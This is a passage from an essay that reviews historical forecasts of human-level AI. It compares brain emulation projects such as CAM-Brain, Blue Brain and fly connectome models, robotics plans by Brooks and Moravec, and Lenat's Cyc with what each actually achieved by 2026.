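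Bostrom's estimate, counting from 1997, was "a wild guess: something like fifteen years". He thought that by 2012 researchers might know the brain's basic principles well enough to program them, without understanding the whole brain or modeling it realistically. The experiments on ferrets and Braille readers support his view that there are few principles to find, but they don't show how long finding them will take. He based his estimate on the recent pace of the field. Computational neuroscience had hardly existed in 1982, and better electrodes, scanners and drugs were on the way. In a 2008 postscript he gave superintelligence less than a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033.

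Neuroscientists were still arguing about basic principles well after 2012. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists on how the brain stores long-term memories. About 70 percent agreed that the brain stores them mainly through the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, but there was no consensus on which physical details matter. Only 46 percent thought that anyone could, even in principle, read a specific memory from a perfect snapshot of a brain's structure, and 32 percent disagreed. Bostrom could fairly reply that engineers do not need to settle the biology, and they did go on to build powerful learning networks. But they trained those networks with backpropagation, a method of correcting errors that he had called biologically unrealistic and thought unsuitable for networks of more than a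 few thousand neurons.

### CAM-Brain and the robot kitten

The most concrete promise came from Hugo de Garis, who led the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a telecommunications research institute in Kyoto. In 1993 his project set out to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. It was called CAM-Brain, after cellular automata, which are grids of simple cells that each change state according to their neighbors. In the 1997 abstract of *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, de Garis wrote that his group had already created circuits containing 10 million neurons and expected to reach the target on time. He hoped that by the end of 1997 he would have a special-purpose computer, a robot kitten, and a plan for a brain of 10,000 modules to control the kitten.

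De Garis did not know how to design such a brain, so he planned to evolve it in pieces. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) describes each piece, or module, as a cube of 13,824 cells, 24 along each side. Some cells began as neurons in random positions, and the rest were blank. Every cell carried six bits of growth instructions, such as to go straight, turn left or split. The neurons sent out growth signals, which followed these instructions and turned blank cells into branches that would carry pulses to or from a neuron. Once the module had grown, each neuron added up the pulses arriving from its neighbors and fired when the total passed a threshold.

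An engineer chose an input and the output he wanted, and the computer scored how closely each module's pulses matched that output. It kept the best modules from a population of 30 to 100, mixed and mutated their instructions, and grew the next generation. Producing one finished module took 200 to 600 generations and as many as 60,000 tests.

An earlier machine from MIT needed up to 69 minutes to evolve one module, so a simple insect-like brain of 10,000 modules would have taken about 500 days. ATR therefore hired Genobyte, Michael Korkin's company in Colorado, to build the CAM-Brain Machine, which did the growing, testing and breeding directly in 72 reprogrammable chips. De Garis and his colleagues expected it to evolve a module in about a second. By their own figures the longest runs would have taken more than five seconds, which was still hundreds of times faster than before. The machine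 had room for 32,768 modules of up to 1,152 neurons each, or 37.7 million neurons in total. The group rounded this up to 40 million, a twenty-fifth of the original goal of a billion, which they maintained was "still reachable if we really want".

The group described modules it had evolved in software while waiting for the machine. Each did one small job. One detected whether exactly one of its two inputs was on, and got 240 out of 256 outputs right after about 20 generations of evolution. Another stayed silent for 30 clock ticks, fired for 20 and then stopped. The group was proudest of a module that detected a line moving down a grid of 144 inputs, much as certain cells in a cat's visual cortex do. In 90 ticks it fired 35 more times for the moving line than for random dots. The group had no idea how the module did this, and conceded that its method gave "superior engineering, but inferior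 science".

The finished brain was to control Robokoneko, a robot kitten about 25 centimeters long with 23 motors and a camera. The group chose a kitten partly to attract media attention, which they hoped would bring funding beyond 2001. *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* (Bashor, 1999) reported that de Garis expected it to be moving around a laboratory within a couple of years. His test of success was whether the kitten could keep an average person amused for half an hour.

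At one second each, the machine could have evolved all 32,768 modules in about nine hours. People had the harder job of deciding what every module should do and how to connect them, and de Garis had no theory of how to do it. He planned to spend 1999 working up from one module to 10, then 50, and eventually 32,000. His group foresaw that "human creativity lag" would become the bottleneck, so de Garis wanted Japan to employ 2,000 "evolutionary engineers" from 2000 to 2005 to build a brain of ten million modules. Each engineer would have had to specify about four modules every working day.

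CAM-Brain was inspired by the brain but did not copy the wiring of a real animal. Its neurons started in random places, artificial evolution chose their connections, and people were to design the overall layout. It also differed from the learning machine Bostrom had in mind, because a module did not change with experience once it had evolved. De Garis and his colleagues only speculated that pulses circulating inside later modules might serve as a kind of memory. CAM-Brain would have had far more neurons than a fruit fly's brain, but there was no reason to expect it to be as capable.

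De Garis left Japan before finishing the work. According to *Hugo de Garis*, an undated profile from his time at the research company Starlab, Genobyte had built four of the machines, priced at $400,000 each. It could build only a few more to the same design because the manufacturer had stopped making one of the chips. Starlab paid his salary but did not give the project the backing it needed. The billion-neuron brain did not appear in 2001. By the time of the profile, de Garis thought that real AI was "still many decades away" and had come to agree with Kurzweil that researchers would first have to scan the brain. De Garis expected that to be possible in a decade or two.

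### Blue Brain

The Blue Brain researchers tried to reproduce real tissue. In 2005 they planned to build their first column of 10,000 neurons, with between 10 and 100 million synapses, within two to three years. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole human brain in this much detail in real time would need about 2 × 10^19 ops, a hundred times his own high estimate. He hoped the project would provide hard evidence of how much computing power is enough.

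By 2024 the team had modeled much more than one column. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a model of 36 cubic millimeters of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The model has 420 times as many neurons as the original column, but only about one for every 20,000 in a human brain.

The team built this model without a wiring map of the tissue, because none existed. They placed computer-generated neurons of 60 types at realistic densities and connected them wherever their branches came close together. Then they removed connections until the number of synapses matched what experimenters had counted. The model's spontaneous activity resembled that of a living brain, and when the researchers silenced chosen neurons, the model responded as animals had in the laboratory. But the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac criticized the method for producing a brain that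 is realistic only "in the statistical sense". Many combinations of neurons and synapses can also produce much the same overall activity, so a good match does not prove that the model works the way the tissue does.

### Wiring maps

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study set out a roadmap for whole brain emulation, and the 2025 report measures progress against it. The study distinguished a simulation, which only has to give the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. The report illustrates this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

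To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its connections and recordings of its neurons' activity, which they can use to build a running model. Mapping has become much cheaper. The 2025 report puts the cost per neuron at about $16,500 for the first map of a worm's nervous system and roughly $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. Recording has also improved, from a few thousand neurons at once in 2008, which researchers followed by making them glow when active, to about a million in a mouse now. The table shows the progress in mapping and recording.

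| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Whole nervous system, in about ten animals | About half |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80 percent of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 166,700 | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimeter, 0.2 percent of the brain | About a million |
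| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimeter, 0.00007 percent of the brain | Hundreds at most |

Researchers mapped the worm's nervous system first, in 1986. It took another 26 years for more powerful computers to make new studies of this kind possible, according to Emmons's *The beginning of connectomics* (2015). The fly's numbers come from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), which announced the largest map of a whole brain so far. Researchers cut the fly's nervous system into extremely thin slices, photographed them with electron microscopes, and used AI to trace each neuron from one slice to the next. People then corrected the mistakes, and the whole reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor.

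At that rate a human brain would take about 23 million years of labor, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. In the human sample, experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting each neuron, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000. Correcting 86 billion neurons at that speed would take about 150 million years of full-time work. Better AI is reducing the need for correction, and according to the 2025 report, completely mapping a few cubic millimeters of mammal brain is affordable. Data storage is also an obstacle, because images of a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or more than two billion one-terabyte disks, though compression can shrink such data by a factor of up to 128.

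### Running the maps

The fly is the most advanced case of turning a wiring map into behavior. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of a fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, connected to a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the fly walking, turning and grooming its antennae, with the simulated neurons producing each movement. The model's neurons simply add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, so the demonstration suggests that the wiring alone determines a good deal of behavior. Real flies also learn, and a male remembers being rejected by a female, but the model's connections never change and it cannot form memories.

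Much larger simulations exist, but they contain far less information about any real brain. A Japanese group used the K supercomputer to simulate 68 billion neurons of the human cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. A later project, the Digital Twin Brain, ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than a living brain. Its builders estimated the connections from brain scans that divide the brain into blocks three millimeters across, and gave the model 47.8 trillion synapses, although the cortex alone has about 164 trillion. After the team tuned the model to match scans of people looking at pictures, its activity correlated well with those scans. Computers can now simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, but nobody knows how to connect them the way a particular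 person's brain does.

Some scientists now use "digital twin" for models that do not contain individual neurons. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a project to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). If the model works, it may predict a good deal about how brains respond. By the roadmap's definition it would still be a simulation, because the imaging cannot show which neurons are connected.

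### How far off is a human emulation?

The neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave median dates of around 2045 for a worm emulation, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. These dates deserve only modest confidence. Fewer than one in eight of the invited scientists took part, even though the researchers paid participants, and nobody has a record of forecasting this kind of work a century ahead. The median respondent also saw only about a 40 percent chance that a preserved brain's structure would be enough to build a working emulation. The date for humans is about a hundred years later than Kurzweil's 2030. Much of the difference arises because Kurzweil expected human-level machines based on the brain's general design, while the survey asked about complete emulations.

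Memory and communication between chips are now bigger obstacles than raw speed. The 2025 report estimates that a single top graphics chip can do the arithmetic for a model of a mouse brain with simple neurons. But the model needs one to two terabytes of memory, several times what the chip holds, and a model spread over many chips spends much of its time passing signals between them.

The harder problem is to work out what each neuron does from the way it looks. Wiring maps show where the synapses are but reveal little about how strong they are, which receptors they contain or how they change with learning. They also leave out the hormones and other chemicals that alter the behavior of whole circuits. In a small transparent animal, researchers can fill some of these gaps by observing the neurons' activity. They have no prospect of doing so for every neuron in a living human brain, because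 light does not penetrate far enough and electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the cells. Scientists have had a wiring map of the roundworm's roughly 300 neurons for forty years, yet their models still reproduce only some of its behaviors.

The 2025 report therefore proposes starting with worms, flies and young fish, because researchers can record neural activity and map the wiring in the same animal. If they can learn to predict a neuron's behavior from its structure in these animals, they could apply the rule to mammals, whose brains they can map but not fully record. The report estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, a quarter of the number de Garis wanted for Japan alone.

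## When were robots expected to reach human level, and what came of it?

The roboticists hoped to manage without most of the neuroscience that brain simulation needed. They took from biology mainly the order in which abilities appeared, where perception and movement came long before reasoning. Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec based different plans on that order. Brooks built robots out of simple reflexes, then tried to raise one like an infant, and his plan included no date for human-level AI. Moravec expected companies to build and sell increasingly capable robots, and he published a schedule that ended with a humanlike machine by 2040.

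### Brooks's layers

According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), most AI researchers in the mid-1980s thought a mobile robot needed three systems: one to turn sonar or camera readings into a model of the world, one to plan using that model, and one to carry out the plan. Brooks had spent a decade working in this tradition. Because sensors are unreliable, the model was always somewhat wrong, and in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I*, Brooks recalls being buried in mathematics for estimating its errors. Insects get around well with very few neurons, so he concluded that evolution had probably begun with simple connections between perception and action rather than with a three-dimensional model.

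Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, turned this idea into a design. The engineer builds the control program in layers, each of which adds a behavior to a robot that already works. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things. It treats each obstacle the sonar detects as a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance, and moves the robot in the direction of the combined force. Once this layer works, the engineer leaves it unchanged and adds another that makes the robot wander. The wandering layer supplies a heading, which the program treats as one more force, so the robot still avoids obstacles as it wanders. A further layer finds distant places that seem reachable and steers the robot toward them, replacing the wandering layer's commands with its own.

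The lower layers keep running whatever happens in the layers above them. If the exploring layer is too slow to produce a command, the robot goes back to wandering without bumping into anything. With the older design, engineers had to build some version of every stage before the robot could move, whereas Brooks had a working robot as soon as he finished one layer. By 1986 his robot was wandering around laboratories and computer rooms.

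He listed eight levels of ability. Map-making was the fourth, and the top three were reasoning about particular objects, planning changes to the world, and predicting how things in it would behave. The design explained how to add a new layer to the old ones but gave little help with writing a layer that reasons, so the upper four levels were only goals. Work on the lower levels got quite far. A student in his laboratory controlled a six-legged robot with 19 motors and about 60 sensors by running more than 1,500 tiny processes on one chip.

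### Cog

Brooks then went straight from insect-like robots to humanoid ones. *Building Brains for Bodies* (Brooks and Stein, 1993) proposed a five-year project to build a series of them, because enough computing power was plausibly available for the first time. Brooks and Stein thought that people understand abstract ideas partly through their bodies, which is why we speak of "confronting" a fact. Their robot would therefore need a symmetrical torso, to sense when it was losing its balance, and heat sensors on its motors, to register how hard it had been working. It would first learn to respond in the same way to similar things, and later to produce those responses internally when nothing was in front of it. At that point, they thought, its behavior would begin to look symbolic, even though they had not given it a ready-made set of symbols.

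Brooks and Stein's chart of the work planned for 1993 to 1997 runs from eye movements and face recognition to a "proto language", mental rehearsal and imagination. But in the text they expected only to scratch the surface of a few of the problems, and wrote that the main benefits would be "in the striving, rather than in the constructed artifact". Adams, Breazeal and colleagues, in *Humanoid Robots*, likewise describe the purpose as exploring theories of human intelligence. Brooks was bolder in Time, where he said he would like to have a conversation with Cog someday about nothing in particular.

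The first version of Cog had no arms, could not hear, and saw in black and white. By 1998 it had arms, a movable torso, 21 independently controlled joints, hearing and a sense of balance. It had also learned to point. It first learned which eye movement would center an object in its view, then used that knowledge to learn which arm movement would point at the same object. In *Alternative Essences of Intelligence*, Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues (1998) compared this to infant development. A newborn sees poorly and cannot control each joint separately, so it has less to learn at any one time. The group also built separate robot heads. Their vision system could spot a face, turn to look at it and find the eyes, and a head could copy a person's nods and headshakes.

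Human infants learn to do these things early, and Cog never got as far as conversation. This somewhat supports Lenat's objection that Brooks's methods would not scale up to reasoning, but it is only weak evidence against embodied robotics in general, because a small university group built Cog with the parts it could get. For example, Brooks and Stein could not buy a hand that was both interesting and easy to use, so they planned to start with a gripper that might move in only one way.

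### Moravec's four generations

Moravec expected robots to pass through four generations with roughly the mental powers of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. He described them in *Rise of the Robots* and again in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000). He estimated the computing power for each by scaling up his estimate for the retina. By the time of *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003), he had raised all four figures and postponed the dates.

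| Generation | Power, 1999 | Date, 1999 | Power, 2003 | Date, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 MIPS | 2010 | 10,000 MIPS | 2020 |
| Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | None given | 300,000 MIPS | About 2033 |
| Monkey | 5 million MIPS | None given | 10 million MIPS | About 2043 |
| Human | 100 million MIPS | 2040 | 300 million MIPS | About 2053 |

The lizard-like robot would be as big as a person and could do almost any simple chore, such as dusting or taking out the garbage, as long as its program covered the situation. If something unexpected happened, it would do the job badly or stop.

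Mouse-like robots would learn from experience. Their programs would include several ways to do each step, such as gripping a handle from above or below. Other software would reward the robot for finishing quickly or keeping its batteries charged, and punish it for breaking things, so that it gradually shifted to the methods that worked.

A monkey-like robot would rehearse actions in a simulation of its surroundings, including the people in them. If someone asked why there were candles on the table, it could consult the simulation and answer that its owner likes candlelit dinners and it likes to please its owner. Moravec thought this simulator would take thousands of programmers to build. For the last generation, engineers would add powerful reasoning programs to the monkey-like robot. Those programs already existed in a narrow form, but people had to connect their symbols to real things,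 which the simulator would now do.

The date for the lizard moved back ten years in the four years between the two articles. The 2003 article is also inconsistent about the last stage. Moravec wrote that computers might match the brain's power in another 20 or 30 years, that robots might cover the rest of our evolutionary history in about 35, and that the humanlike generation was possible within 50. A chart caption puts human-scale intelligence before 2050. These dates partly refer to different things, but they show how loose his schedule was.

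### Evolution and paying customers

Moravec thought this path would work partly because evolution had already followed it. Natural intelligence developed in small steps through animals that could each survive, so he thought engineers could do the same without a grand theory of the mind. He thought robots had already begun to repeat that development. Around 1950 the psychologist William Grey Walter built electronic "tortoises" that returned to their hutch when their batteries ran low, which Moravec compared to the behavior of bacteria. In about 1980 Moravec's own robot, the Stanford Cart, took five hours to cross 30 meters of obstacles, roughly as a slug might. By 2000 his robots had 1,000 MIPS and could build detailed three-dimensional maps, which put them level with a guppy.

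He also estimated how fast computers were progressing compared with the evolution of animals. Big computers around 1940 could store a few hundred bits, while the wormlike animals of 570 million years ago had a few hundred neurons. Computers reached 100,000 bits by 1955, and the first fish reached perhaps 100,000 neurons 470 million years ago. From comparisons like these, Moravec found that computer memory grew about as much in ten years as the largest nervous systems had in a hundred million, which is ten million times as fast. He admitted that matching one bit to one neuron was arbitrary. A more serious problem is that the comparison measures only size, and a computer with as many bits as a salamander has neurons cannot do what a salamander does.

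The 2003 version of the argument compares the abilities of robots and animals. Animals took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains as capable as a guppy's, and robots made similar progress in about 20 years. At the same rate, the remaining 350 million years of evolution would take robots another 35 years, until about 2038. This works only if the time an ability took to evolve is a good guide to how hard it is to engineer. Moravec asked readers to assume that it is, but his own paradox is a reason to doubt this, because it implies that abilities that evolved long ago are much harder to build than they look.

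His other reason was commercial, since robots have to sell just as animals have to survive. In 1999 only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were working worldwide, and Moravec had a good explanation. Most followed wires under the floor that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to install, and the more advanced ones needed a specialist to program every route. Customers also sent back robots that got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs after a month of perfect work. In his experience, buyers would accept one such failure every six months.

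Moravec thought three-dimensional maps would solve these problems. His program divided a space six meters square and three meters high into eight million cells, and used pictures from several cameras to collect evidence about whether each cell was empty. A robot with such a map could find its own way around. He planned to sell a series of products, and expected each to pay for the research behind the next. The first would be a basketball-sized "navigation head" for forklifts and floor scrubbers, followed by $1,000 robot vacuum cleaners, then models with arms for dusting and picking things up, and by 2010 the lizard-like robot.

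This assumes that customers want what the next stage requires. Someone who wants clean floors will buy the cheapest machine that cleans them, even if it does nothing to advance the development of a robot with a lizard's intelligence. Evolution doesn't favor bigger brains in every species either, and Moravec noted that most of the competition is at the simple end.

### Vacuum cleaners, warehouses and taxis

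Household robots reached the mass market sooner and at a lower price than Moravec had expected. By 2003 iRobot, a company Brooks had co-founded, was selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner for $200. In *Peer Review*, Brooks says the Roomba came directly from the layered design in his 1986 paper, which both reviewers had recommended rejecting. The first successful household robot therefore relied more on reflexes than on the kind of detailed maps Moravec was working on. In mid-2026, Brooks reported in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that iRobot had put 55 million cleaning robots into homes.

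However, those sales did not lead to a general household robot. iRobot was bankrupt by December 2025 (Fortune, 2025), but companies often fail in growing markets, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence about demand. The bigger problem for Moravec's argument is that robots still could not cope with an ordinary house after more than twenty years of sales. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reported that no laboratory had shown a home robot that could get through a cluttered home with even a single step in it. Brooks did not count small four-legged robots, which he considers unsafe around children. He was impressed by how well Amazon's Astro and Matic's vacuum cleaner navigate, but neither can handle steps.

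Moravec's forecast did better in warehouses. In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid to sell a self-driving cart. Customers would train it by pushing it through the building once, and it would then drive itself to any stop on a menu. Brooks's later company, Robust.AI, now has mobile robots in warehouses and factories across North America. He says they run without remote operators and that workers can redirect one by grabbing it. Brooks is describing his own product, but a cart that staff can put to work without a specialist is close to what Moravec had in mind.

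Driverless cars show how long the last part of a problem can take. In 1995 Navlab V, an experimental vehicle from Carnegie Mellon, drove itself for more than 95 percent of the way from Washington, D.C., to San Diego, using a laptop with 25 MIPS. Thirty years later Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, was carrying passengers in five major American cities and planning to reach ten in 2026. Its cars still need help from people, including remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light and gig workers who get about $20 for jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open.

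During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections where the traffic lights were out. The cars sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests came in at once that waiting cars blocked the streets. In May 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways after several safety incidents. Even so, driving a stranger across a city is harder than most of the chores on Moravec's list for 2010. But the cars lack the lizard's versatility, since they can do only this one job.

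### Humanoids and learned control

By 2025 investors were putting billions of dollars into humanoid robots. Many of the companies building them hoped that large neural networks would give robots the general skill that programmers had not managed to write by hand. Some used vision-language-action models, which learn from many examples to turn camera images and instructions into movements. If this works, engineers can skip Moravec's lizard stage, in which people program every chore, and build robots that learn from the start.

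Brooks's January 2026 review describes a large gap between what companies promised and what their robots could do. The robots mostly picked things up with a slow pinch, and their batteries lasted minutes. Companies released videos of robots handling objects by themselves, but in front of an audience a person controlled them remotely. The companies' plans for home robots also relied on remote operators. A video shows that a robot succeeded at least once, but a household needs to know how often it will drop a cup, and Moravec's customers wanted six months without a serious mistake. Some manufacturers agreed with Brooks. He quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report in which Agility Robotics' chief technology officer said his company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work".

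Brooks is an informed critic, but he has a commercial interest in the question because his company Robust.AI sells wheeled robots. He has built humanoids since 1992, and another of his companies, Rethink Robotics, delivered thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories. One of them ran for 35,236 hours, about four years of continuous use, before its owner shut it down in 2025. His list of faults describes robots at the start of 2026, and engineers may fix some of those faults quickly, but his explanation for why the robots are clumsy should hold for longer.

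In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that spending more on training will not make current robots dexterous. He thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing from it. The human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch. Brooks distinguishes being situated (responding to what is happening in the world) from being embodied (acting on the world physically and feeling the results). A robot that chats and makes suitable facial expressions is situated but hardly uses its body. To close a heavy door quietly, a robot must also control the door's momentum. Brooks believes that today's training methods leave out forces and treat robots like characters in a video game. This would explain why humanoids can perform practiced somersaults on a hard floor but cannot be trusted to walk over a dropped towel.

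The disagreement is about whether a robot can learn enough about forces from pictures and recorded movements. Brooks is confident that robots won't be able to do this in the next ten years. He also argues, less confidently, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether. He would clearly be wrong if robots with little sense of touch began to handle unfamiliar objects reliably in homes they had never seen.

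Safety would still be a problem even with better hands. Industrial robots must have a stop button that cuts the power, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on somebody. Several manufacturers have turned to lighter robots, which do less damage when they fall. But these are too weak to help an old person out of bed, and care for the elderly is one of the main reasons for building humanoids.

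### What failed first

If computing power doubled every eighteen months from 1999, a desktop computer would have enough for the lizard in about 2003, the mouse in 2009 and the monkey in 2017. Affordable hardware roughly kept to this pace, but the lizard-like robot did not appear in 2010 or in 2020.

Lack of demand was not the first problem either. Millions of people bought robot vacuum cleaners, and investors later funded humanoids long before these could do useful work. Moravec was wrong about what the early sales would lead to, but a company with a robot that could do almost any simple chore would have easily found customers.

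The software was the first part to fall short. Programmers learned to make robots find their way around, but by 2010 they had not written programs that could handle the variety of objects in an ordinary home. The remote-controlled demonstrations are good evidence that much of what is missing is in the control program, because the same robot can do chores under a person's control that it cannot do reliably on its own.

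The body was also a bigger obstacle than Moravec thought. In 1999 he wrote that mechanical arms good enough for manual work already existed and only the artificial brain was missing. Brooks wrote in 2018 that the hands on widely used robots had not improved in forty years. By 2026 he saw real progress in suction grippers, but very little in hands with fingers.

Moravec had said he would be proved wrong if computers matched the whole brain's power and robots still could not acquire some human or animal skill, since that would mean brains have an ability that computers lack. By his estimate of the brain's power, affordable hardware reached that level in about 2025. Manual dexterity is the obvious candidate for such a skill. It is too early to say he was wrong, because engineers have had this hardware for only a short time and he did not expect the humanlike robot until 2040. Poor sensors could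 explain robots' clumsiness just as well as a missing ability in computers could.

### Brooks's later predictions

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen no earlier than a certain year. The table lists the main predictions about robots, with his view of them in mid-2026.

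| Prediction | Earliest date | Brooks's view in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot carries packages from a van to inside the front door | 2025 in a laboratory, 2028 in use | No plausible demonstration; 2028 date counted as correct |
| A robot helps elderly people physically with several tasks | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task; counted as correct |
| A robot gets around almost any American home | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product | No laboratory demonstration |
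| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030, and by 2040 | Open |
| An AI system has a continuing existence at the level of a mouse | 2030 | Open |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | Open |
| A robot understands people as a six-year-old does | After 2050 | Open |

A prediction of this kind can fail only if the event comes early, so slow progress always counts in its favor. Brooks marked the two predictions for 2028 as correct eighteen months ahead of time, because he had seen no real progress in more than eight years. That is reasonable, but the predictions could still turn out to be wrong. He also says he was too optimistic overall, because he had expected working demonstrations by now.

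His scoring is more questionable for taxis. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pickup and drop-off point before 2032. Most people would say Waymo already offers this, but Brooks doesn't count it because people still help the cars remotely. Yet he counts services like Waymo's when scoring another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach fifty large American cities before 2028. This makes the second prediction harder to get right, and he still expects it to hold, but he is using two definitions of "driverless" in the same review.

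Brooks and Moravec differ much less about the early stages than about the later ones. Moravec's revised date for a mouse-like robot was about 2033, and Brooks would not rule out a mouse-level system from 2030. Moravec expected the step from mouse to human level to take about twenty years, whereas Brooks expected even a doglike robot no earlier than 2048 and wrote in 2018 that human-level AI would probably take hundreds of years. He admits that he did not foresee large language models, which make his estimate of hundreds of years look much too long for mental work. They have had far less effect on his predictions about robot hands. In 2025 he predicted that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

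## When was symbolic AI expected to reach human level, and what came of it?

Supporters of symbolic AI could start at once on ordinary computers, because their approach needed no map of the brain and no robot hand. Their problem was the labor of writing down everything the program would need to know. Douglas Lenat's team began doing this for Cyc in 1984. Lenat scheduled a crossover for 1994, after which he expected the program to learn mostly by reading. John McCarthy, who had worked on logic-based AI since 1958, thought the field still lacked basic ideas and would not commit to a date for human-level AI.

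### How Cyc draws a conclusion

Cyc's knowledge base consists of assertions written in a formal language called CycL. People write facts about the world as statements of logic, and the program searches for ways to combine them into conclusions. *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023) describes this method as a classic one that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognized.

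Suppose a user enters that Mary is eating lunch and asks whether she is asleep. In simplified notation, five assertions are enough to answer.

| Assertion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(isa Lunch1 EatingLunch)` | Lunch1 is a particular lunch |
| `(eater Lunch1 Mary)` | Mary is the one eating it |
| `(genls EatingLunch Eating)` | Every lunch is a case of eating |
| `(implies (and (isa ?E Eating) (eater ?E ?P)) (awakeDuring ?P ?E))` | People are awake while they eat |
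| `(implies (awakeDuring ?P ?E) (not (asleepDuring ?P ?E)))` | Nobody is awake and asleep at once |

The names with question marks are blanks that the program can fill in. It can work backward from the question. The last rule gives the answer "not asleep" if Mary is awake during Lunch1. The fourth implies that she is awake if Lunch1 is a case of eating and she is the eater. The first and third assertions establish that Lunch1 is a case of eating, and the second identifies Mary as the eater. The program can then print each step of the reasoning with the assertion that supports it.

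Nobody had to enter anything about Mary's sleep. The rule about eating also covers breakfasts and picnics, so a few rules can produce a very large number of conclusions. Giving the lunch its own name also lets the team later add where it took place or who paid without rewriting the earlier assertions.

Most of Cyc's assertions are true only by default. Lenat's 1995 example was that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. This default fails in total darkness and during heart surgery. The team therefore put each assertion into one or more contexts with stated assumptions, such as that there is enough light. Hiltzik (2001) explains in *Birth of a Thinking Machine* that contexts also let Cyc include both the assertion that Dracula is a vampire and the assertion that vampires do not exist, because the first is true in fiction and the second in the physical world.

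When assertions conflict, the program collects the arguments on each side and compares them. The team originally gave every assertion a number for how certain it was. This became unmanageable because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and a difference in the fifth decimal place could decide which rule won. The team replaced the numbers with assertions that one thing is less likely than another.

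Finding the right five assertions among a million is much harder than combining them. Lenat gave up any guarantee that Cyc would find every conclusion that follows from its assertions, to get a richer language and faster answers. His team wrote specialized methods for common kinds of reasoning, such as reasoning about mutually exclusive categories. Cyc had about two dozen of these methods in 1989 and eventually more than 1,100. The team turned off the most general method in 2010 because it was so slow that Cyc ran faster without it.

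### Why Lenat put knowledge before learning

Lenat had first tried to build programs that learn. In the 1970s he wrote AM, which began with 78 mathematical concepts and 243 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. For example, it arrived at division by looking for the inverse of multiplication. AM rediscovered much known mathematics, then drifted back to elementary arithmetic and stopped finding anything new. His next program, Eurisko, could also invent new rules of thumb. It won a national space-battle tournament in 1981 and again in 1982 by finding loopholes in the rules. But Lenat had thrown out its bad ideas each morning, and he credited himself with 60 percent of the 1981 victory. Eurisko eventually ran out of discoveries too.

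Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, blamed this on how little the programs knew. He argued that we learn mostly at the fringe of what we already know, often by analogy. Someone who knows about both medicine and war can ask whether vaccination has a military counterpart. A program that knows only set theory has nothing to draw such an analogy from, so it learns too slowly to ever know much.

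Reading has the same difficulty, as in Lenat's example of the box and the pen. He also liked to cite HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, which wishes its teacher good morning and says it is ready for its first lesson. Lenat pointed out that HAL must already have known what a morning is and how people address doctors, according to Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*, which reprints part of a 2001 article by Clive Thompson.

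In 1989 Lenat saw two ways to give a machine this starting knowledge. One was to work out all the instincts and drives that evolution has built into people, put them into a suitable body, and let the machine grow up. Brooks later attempted something close to this with Cog. The other, which Lenat chose, was to "prime the pump" by writing down the tens of millions of facts and rules that a newspaper writer assumes every reader knows.

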